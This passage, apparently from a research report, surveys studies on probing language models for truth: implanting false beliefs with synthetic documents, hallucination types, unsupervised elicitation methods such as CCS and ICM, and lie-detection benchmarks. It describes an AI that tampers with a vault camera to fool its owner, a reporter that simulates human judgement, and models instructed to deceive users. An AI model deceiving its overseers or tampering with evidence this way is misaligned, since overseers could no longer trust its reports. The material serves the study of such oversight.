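Another way to separate truth from belief is to change what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated documents such as news articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as established, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them along with ordinary web text. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, instead of the actual 350°F. The trained models applied such claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly stuck to them when another model argued against them.

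The researchers then trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions, and it worked on other sets of simple true and false statements. On the implanted claims, it usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Training the model did not change the facts themselves, such as cakes baking at 350°F, so the probe's classifications reflected the training rather than the facts.

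The probe also made these errors when the researchers didn't train the models and only gave them a persuasive instruction asserting the false claim. These models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe can therefore reflect what the current text asserts, even if the model doesn't hold to it for long. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar effect in dialogues with a Qwen model, where a fixed truth probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

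A stricter probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe with labels for all but one of the 60 topics at a time. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's original training data ended. Its successes may not show that the model disbelieved the claims, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. Someone looking for a model's natural mistakes would also lack the list of known falsehoods that the researchers used to train the probe.

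### Why some mistakes look like knowledge

Models also acquire false beliefs without anyone planting them. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that many errors arise the same way as correct answers. "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to answer some questions about Obama correctly, but it may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". (Their example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago, seems to be the same kind of mistake, since he taught law there and studied elsewhere.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland simply because the sentence needs a city.

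The researchers call the Chicago error an associated hallucination and the Portland error an unassociated one. To sort errors into these groups, they stopped the model's attention mechanism from carrying information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next words changed. The probabilities should change a lot if the answer depends on what the model has learned about Obama, and little if the model is only supplying a plausible city.

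The threshold was the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated errors and the rest as unassociated errors. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below it. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

The researchers then tested how well several checks could tell each group of errors from correct answers. The scores for Llama are AUROCs.

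| What the check uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's or thing's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page-view scores in the bottom row use nothing from the model, yet they reach 0.87 on unassociated errors, so much of the probes' success there may come from recognising obscure names. On associated errors, the probes did better than page views or probability, but not by enough to make them reliable. Results for a Mistral model were similar, with a best score of 0.63 on associated errors.

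Part of the pattern follows from the sorting method, because the researchers used attention to define the groups and then tested a check based on attention. But other measurements show a similar pattern. When they altered activations at the name or at the end of the prompt, the answers changed about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. In roughly the most popular third of questions, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If a check caught every unassociated error but no associated ones, about one in five of the answers it passed would still be wrong. Users might be especially inclined to trust the answers that passed, since models generally do better on famous subjects.

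Associated errors resemble stable mistakes because the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, and consistency checks also had trouble detecting them. But the researchers sorted the errors by their dependence on the name, not by whether the model repeated or endorsed them, so the two categories may not match exactly. The experiment also covered only short factual completions.

### Can a probe catch repeated mistakes anyway?

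Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on mistakes that models repeat. The main dataset, FinQA, gives an excerpt from a company's financial filing and asks for a figure such as a percentage change. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered each question once, then eight more times. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight others matched it. Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

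On those confident answers, probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best single signal from the models' outputs, such as the answer's probability or the model's own true-or-false verdict, reached 0.55 to 0.62. The probes' advantage was largest when a model had found the right numbers but used the wrong operation or sign. This is good evidence that activations can contain usable information about repeated mistakes.

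It is less clear that the probes detected the mistakes themselves. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer still scored 0.70 to 0.73, so much of the signal seems to be about which questions the model tends to get wrong. In a pilot test on all answers, not only confident ones, a probe on a network with random weights scored 0.625. Such a network has learned nothing, so that score must come from surface features of the text. Wang also defined confidence by repetition alone, and a model might have rejected some of these answers if asked. Lu's mistakes were endorsed but not always repeated, so neither experiment isolates mistakes that a model both repeats and endorses.

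The probes also needed thousands of answers that Wang could mark automatically. On another set of financial questions, their AUROCs fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below those of the output signals. But within FinQA, a reviewer with time to check a fifth of the Qwen model's answers would find 40% of its confident errors by following the probe, compared with 23% by following the model's own verdicts.

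The advantage may be much smaller when a user wants to check all answers and already has good output signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into one strong check. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

### Common misconceptions

Probes get their most favourable results on common misconceptions, which are a natural source of stable mistakes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has any internal sign that this is wrong. They ran models on the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, trained probes to tell them apart, and tested the probes on questions not used in training.

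In a comparison of four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while measures based on the models' outputs, including semantic entropy and P(True), had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the probes' advantage nearly disappeared. P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for one Qwen model, and a simple method based on the average activations of correct and wrong answers reached 0.91 to 0.97.

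The direction the probes found also affected what models wrote. Adding it to the Qwen model's activations lowered the share of wrong answers on new TruthfulQA questions from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the share to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses this direction when answering, at least on this kind of question.

It is less clear whether the probes detect truth. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other datasets. For GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, the probe reached 0.80 on TruthfulQA and 0.50 on the others. So small a model is unlikely to encode reliably which popular beliefs are false. The probe may instead have learned a pattern in the dataset, such as correct answers that deny what people commonly believe. The researchers ruled out answer length as the explanation and showed that the probes still worked on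 paraphrased answers, but neither test excludes a pattern in the content of the answers.

Training on several datasets together helped considerably. For five models with at least 1 billion parameters, average AUROC on a dataset left out of training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. This is encouraging for someone who has labels on several subjects but not on the one they need to check. However, the answers came from the datasets rather than the models, and the researchers didn't separate misconceptions each model held from ones it would have rejected. The results therefore show that probes can recognise many common misconceptions after training on similar ones, but not how well they do on misconceptions a model believes, which is where Lu's directions failed on the same dataset.

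### Does a model's own network contain extra information?

If a probe only detects which questions are hard, it shouldn't matter much which model's activations it reads. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's activations while it processed the question, and others read a different model's. If the model's own activations gave better predictions, that would suggest it has what the researchers call privileged knowledge, meaning information about its correctness that an outside observer can't get.

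On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's for predicting whether its answers were correct. Another model's activations worked about as well for two of the three main models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, which could hide any signal specific to one model. If Gemma and Llama usually fail on the same questions, a probe can predict Llama's failures from signs of difficulty in Gemma's activations.

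The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now outperformed probes on the other model's, by about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger model, the gain in AUROC was typically 0.015 to 0.034, and the reported figures imply that probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The advantage appeared in the middle layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal from the model's own recall of facts. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one dataset the other models' activations worked better.

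A model's activations therefore contain some information about factual recall, but too little to sort its answers reliably on the questions where this is needed. The experiment provides less evidence about stable mistakes. The probes used only the question, so they predicted failure without evaluating any particular answer. The experiment also covered only questions where two models differed, which excluded mistakes both models made.

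### When the probe and the answer disagree

A user with access to a model's activations may find that a probe classifies one of the model's confident answers as false. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has more accurate information than its answer shows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In the paper's example, a model assigns a 70% probability to the claim that the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations classifies the claim as false.

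Probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the gap was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions and about 21 points on a set of factual claims. But in most disagreements, the probe or the model was uncertain. Sometimes the model answered confidently when the probe's estimate was near 50%, and in other cases the probe was more accurate on some questions and the model on others. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors.

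Averaging the two sets of probabilities improved on the probe alone in four of six comparisons. On science questions, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. So a disagreement is a reason to check an answer, but weak evidence that the model holds a different belief. Acting on a disagreement automatically can also do harm. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes flagged errors that models' stated confidence missed, but prompting a model again after a flag made correct work wrong about as often as it fixed wrong work.

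Disagreement can also arise because a model has trouble following the instructions for its reply. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers to mathematics, science and trivia questions. A probe trained on activations from the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, and the models' stated verdicts scored 0.665.

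The researchers compared activations for the same answer under different instructions to find out whether the underlying judgement had changed. Suppose an answer gives activations of (2, 1) under one instruction and (2, −3) under another. Only the second number has changed, so it presumably reflects how the model has to express its verdict. A probe that adds the two numbers would score the answer 3 and then −1. Without the second number, it would score the answer 2 both times. In a real network, the researchers typically found about eight directions that changed with the instructions, and removed those from the probe. This step doesn't need labels, though training the original probe does.

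The corrected probe had an AUROC of 0.802 on the negated question, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained for that question. It also worked when the instructions swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The activations can therefore still encode a judgement when changed instructions make the reply unreliable, and a check of the reply alone would miss it.

The method still recovers the model's judgement. In a further test, the researchers trained the probe on the model's ordinary yes-or-no verdicts instead of on correct answers. In cases where the model contradicted itself when they negated the question, the corrected probe predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953, whether or not that verdict was right. If a model firmly believes that cakes bake at 450°F, removing the effect of the instructions should only make that belief easier to read.

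## Can truth be found with no labels at all?

Most of the probes described so far learned from examples that people had labelled true or false. Those labels include any mistakes the people made, and nobody can supply labels for questions beyond human expertise. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that train without labels.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain the difficulty. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. A model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the misleading picture correctly,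 the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the owner would see only a diamond.

The owner wants to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

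Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports its location. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. People are always right in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the reporter. If the people labelling the cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

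Better labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. One that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right but still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about labels from people with AI assistants. They reason about the worst case, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it would. Harris and colleagues use the distinction between simulating a human and reporting the truth to explain why they train a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will then respond as it would to an ideal evaluator.

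The problem concerns what this report calls known falsehoods. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. A perfect direct translator, like a perfect lie detector, would therefore not catch the predictor's own mistakes.

### A probe that has to be consistent

One way to avoid copying human judgements is to search a model's activations, without using those judgements, for something that behaves as truth must. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the answer to a clear-cut question. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs a set of yes-or-no questions but no answers. A program writes two versions of each question, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No", runs both through a model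 and records the activations.

The two versions differ most obviously in their last word, so the next step, normalization, removes that word's effect. Suppose a model had a single activation with these values.

| Text | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | 4 | −1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | −6 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | −4 | 1 |

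The "Yes" versions average 5 and the "No" versions average −5. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1 for both correct answers and −1 for both wrong ones.

A probe then turns the normalized activations into a number between 0 and 1 for each version. Call these p(yes) and p(no). Each is meant to be the probability that its version is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

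[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 every time.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
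| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the top row that gives 0.85, or "yes". The second row has the same loss but gives "no", so Burns and colleagues took whichever direction scored better, as with the label-free probes mentioned earlier. They also describe a way to choose the direction without labels, using statements joined by "and", but they didn't use it in their main results.

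"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method, which trains probes without labels, on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common. Probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time.

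Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a list of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This hardly affected most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to find knowledge that the model's answers didn't show, though the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the wrong answers did, since a list of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when the researchers took activations from a later part of the network.

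Burns and colleagues note that their method can work only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. They did not test the method on a model that was lying.

### Truth is not the only thing that flips

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a separate study from the one on semantic entropy, proved that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. The questions can be divided into two groups by any rule, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, has zero loss because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0.

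A second proof starts with any trained probe and any set of questions. Replacing both of the probe's probabilities for each of those questions with one minus their value reverses its answers. The loss stays the same, provided that it treats high and low probabilities symmetrically (the original loss slightly favours low ones).

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a weighted sum of activations could produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

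A more realistic experiment introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone supposedly copies. Each prompt gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as Alice's. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This makes sense because only one of "positive" and "negative" can agree with Alice, so agreement flips between the two versions just as truth does. It's less clear that the model was representing what Alice believed, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

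In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. Alice classified them correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that Alice gets those wrong on purpose because of a dislike of capitalism. The model then saw a new text about a company, without Alice's answer. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights, so someone without labels would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

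Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the data vary most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In Burns and colleagues' earlier tests, a version of PCA was right 70.1% of the time and CCS 71.2%. So the consistency rule seems to contribute little. Both methods mostly find the property that the model represents most strongly, and on simple datasets that property is often whether the answer is correct.

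Adding more rules of logic may not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many different people, including political groups and followers of various superstitions, because this helps predict what they write. Such beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so someone could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. If they are right, a method that avoids human labels could still end up with a human simulator.

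*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix that sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. In principle, this removes a distraction such as "Banana" if the prompts that share it fall into one cluster. When Canavan and colleagues later tried it on maths problems where the distraction was a professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference.

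### Using the model's own verdicts as labels

Another approach trains the probe on a signal closer to truth. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step about whether a statement was correct and then state its confidence. Their method, IRIS, uses that confidence as a substitute label and trains a small network to predict it from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The training includes corrections that make it less sensitive to wrong labels.

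| Dataset | IRIS | CCS | Asking the model to reason and judge | Same activations, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 90.4% | 63.2% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| ChatGPT's answers to hard questions | 70.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 76.7% |
| Continuations of Wikipedia articles | 68.4% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 77.8% |

These are large gains over CCS, and on simple statements IRIS came within a percentage point of training on real labels. But on biomedical answers, where many users would need help, IRIS was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.9% for asking the model directly.

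IRIS can improve on the model's stated verdicts when their errors are scattered, because the probe learns the overall pattern and ignores some of the noise. This doesn't help with a consistent mistake, because the model will confidently label it as true. In one test, Srey and colleagues had the model write its own training set of 32 statements, half true and half false. One of the statements it wrote as false was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was the company's motto for years. Accuracy on the simple statements was still 86.3%, so a few such errors did little harm there.

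### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that judges a whole set of labels at once. ICM searches for labels that fit together according to a base model, then trains the model on them.

The search needs a way to score any proposed set of labels. For each example, a program hides the label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

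score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives every hidden label a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to about −0.42. Under a different labelling, where each probability is 0.6, they add up to about −2.04, so the first labelling scores higher.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true. Given a label saying that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model will predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. The labels false, true, false, true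 therefore get a high score. Labels that were all "true" would also be easy to predict, so the score needs the penalty for contradictions.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
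3. It looks for contradictions and resolves each one by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less and less often as the search goes on.

The program can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

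They tested the method on four tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and the 70B version for the others. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions are correct. In GSM8K verification, it judges whether solutions to school maths problems are correct. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy after training on each kind of label, except for CCS, which trains only a probe.

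| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from individual people, and the researchers scored the results against a majority of four people. The gender task is the most relevant to checking without expertise, because people are bad at it; five annotators were right only about 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate them would have learned many of their mistakes, whereas ICM brought out an ability that the model already had and the annotators lacked.

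Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a model on those labels to score the assistant's work. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding, according to a scoring model that Anthropic used in production.

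Wen and colleagues intended ICM to fail on the earlier example of a personal preference for poems about the sun. It did no better than guessing, because its instructions were only to judge which poem was better.

The method may also be weak on factual questions, because if a model holds related misconceptions, the wrong labels will predict one another as well as correct ones would. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests this too. They added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. A model given ICM's labels as examples did much better than one given the labels with random errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding better. If so, the errors in ICM's labels also form a pattern, which would make them harder to notice.

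### Simpler methods do almost as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so much of the apparent gain from ICM probably comes from showing a base model what the task looks like.

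Bootstrapped few-shot prompting reuses the model's own answers as examples. The model first labels a batch of questions without any examples. The program then puts eight of those answers, four "true" and four "false", into the prompt and has the model label another batch. Up to 128 of the new answers become the examples for the final round. When the researchers also removed contradictions between rounds, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes, while ICM needed hours to label 256 on four high-end chips.

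Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key. It required all answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key marks all four as false, so the program had to label them all true or all false. A model that correctly labeled London false would automatically get the other three right. ICM's 90.9% on that dataset is therefore probably too high.

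They had trouble reproducing ICM as well. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program finished labelling. A user without an answer key would see only the finished labels and wouldn't know to stop the search when accuracy peaked, as a researcher with the key could.

The size of the training set also matters. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near-chance accuracy. They didn't test ICM at that size. They explain that small training sets mostly bring out what a model can already do, while large ones teach it something new, which a model's own labels can't do.

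### When another feature is stronger than truth

All these datasets have convenient features that real problems may lack. Correctness is usually the most salient difference between the examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every example has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these features one at a time. They tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and several kinds of probe, including CCS, PCA and one trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers. They did not test ICM or any method that retrains the whole model.

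To test salience, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. A distraction seems to reduce accuracy more when the model represents it more strongly.

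One test used real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with no artificial distraction added. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated, so a method couldn't do well on one by following the other. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. But nearly all methods' answers still matched political leaning better when the prompt was about factual correctness. Only combinations of several PCA probes avoided this.

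The probe trained on number comparisons failed here too, even though it had learned from correct labels. A third dataset showed that the problem isn't specific to truth. With a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

This is a serious problem for fact-checking on contested subjects, because a method could sort claims neatly into two groups that correspond to political sides rather than to true and false. The prompt would contain the words "factually correct", so a user who didn't know the facts would have little reason to suspect that the method had sorted the claims by politics.

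### When nearly every example is true

The second difficulty is an unbalanced training set. If a good model writes most of the answers, most of them will be right, and a method without labels can't measure how many. This could matter when activations are normalized. In the cats example, suppose the correct answer to both questions were "yes". Both "Yes" versions would then have an activation of 6 and both "No" versions −6. Subtracting each group's average would leave zero everywhere, erasing the information about truth.

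The results only partly fit this explanation. CCS and PCA got worse, as expected, when every maths solution in the training set was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, even though normalization should have removed just as much. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

They also tested a task closer to a security problem. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands that was either harmless or secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% harmless. When it was 99% or 100% harmless, no method trained on it had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, because it never used the unbalanced set. It reached only 0.67 with the 8B model, so this advantage depended on the model. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety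 of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that performance was already low with a balanced set, which they attribute to distractions such as the length of the answers.

### When there is no right answer

The third test of Canavan and colleagues used the mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements described earlier. One of the value judgements, for example, concerned how the law should treat the right to bear arms. To measure whether a method was less confident about these, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the maths solutions:

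relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all scores)

The relative confidence is 100% if the value judgements all score exactly in the middle, and 50% if the two kinds of statement have the same spread and the same average. It can also fall below 50%. For example, if the scores within each kind have a variance of 1 but the two averages are 2 points apart, the variance of all the scores is 2 and the relative confidence is 25%.

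Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8. Some methods mainly learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapped prompting uses each round's answers as examples for the next, so a slight initial leaning could strengthen until the model followed it consistently.

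This test is a rough stand-in for questions that a model can't answer. Most readers can see that a statement about gun rights is a matter of opinion, and the researchers concede that the contrast with maths is unrealistically sharp. A factual question that is too hard for the model looks much like one it can answer, so the user would depend more on the score.

### Two partial repairs

One proposed fix is to combine many probes, which is called ensembling. Truth might be among the hundred or so most salient features even if it isn't the first. Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 probes, pointing either in random directions or along the main directions found by PCA, and added up their scores. Without labels, some probes will point the wrong way and cancel others out. The program therefore adds them one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current total on more than half the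 examples. This aligns the probes with one another, but their total may track politics instead of truth.

The other fix adds easy labelled data. In one version, a single probe must keep the CCS loss low on the hard, unlabelled questions and also correctly answer the labelled number comparisons. The hard questions should steer the probe towards features that matter for the task, and the number comparisons should rule out features unrelated to truth.

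The researchers also combined the two repairs by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. Under their formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on number comparisons gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.6. This helps only if the probes that are better at identifying the larger of two numbers are also better at identifying false political claims.

Both repairs sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes tracked factual correctness on the PolitiFact statements, where the other methods all tracked political leaning, but they did not overcome the influence of toxicity in the online comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, one ensemble that used the easy labels ranked the maths solutions worse than other methods did. No method did well on all three challenges, and the researchers could tell which repair worked on which dataset only because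 they had the answer keys.

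## Can a detector catch statements the model knows are false?

A method that looks for truth without labels can end up sorting claims by politics instead. Detecting lies is a narrower task, because the detector only has to find statements that contradict what the model believes. In principle, the user doesn't need to know the right answer. But anyone testing such a detector has to establish what the model believes before counting a statement as a lie.

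### Establishing that a model knows otherwise

The usual approach, used in the MASK test described earlier, is to compare a model's answer under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times because a model that is guessing also contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions at random. If researchers ask each question once neutrally and once under pressure, the answers will differ half the time, and each difference will look like a lie. If they ask neutrally three times and keep only the questions where all three answers match, they will keep a quarter of the questions. Half of those will still look like lies, or one in eight of the original questions.

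MASK's indirect questions reduce this further. When a model's neutral answers conflicted, Ren and colleagues recorded that it had no belief and didn't count its statement as a lie. They also avoided prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change the model's belief. As a check, they asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had labelled as clearly honest or dishonest.

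Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of honest and lying replies, has a similar safeguard. In one part, the instructions tell a model to deceive the user about whether a statement is true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly about that statement, which excludes cases where the model tries to deceive but doesn't know the truth.

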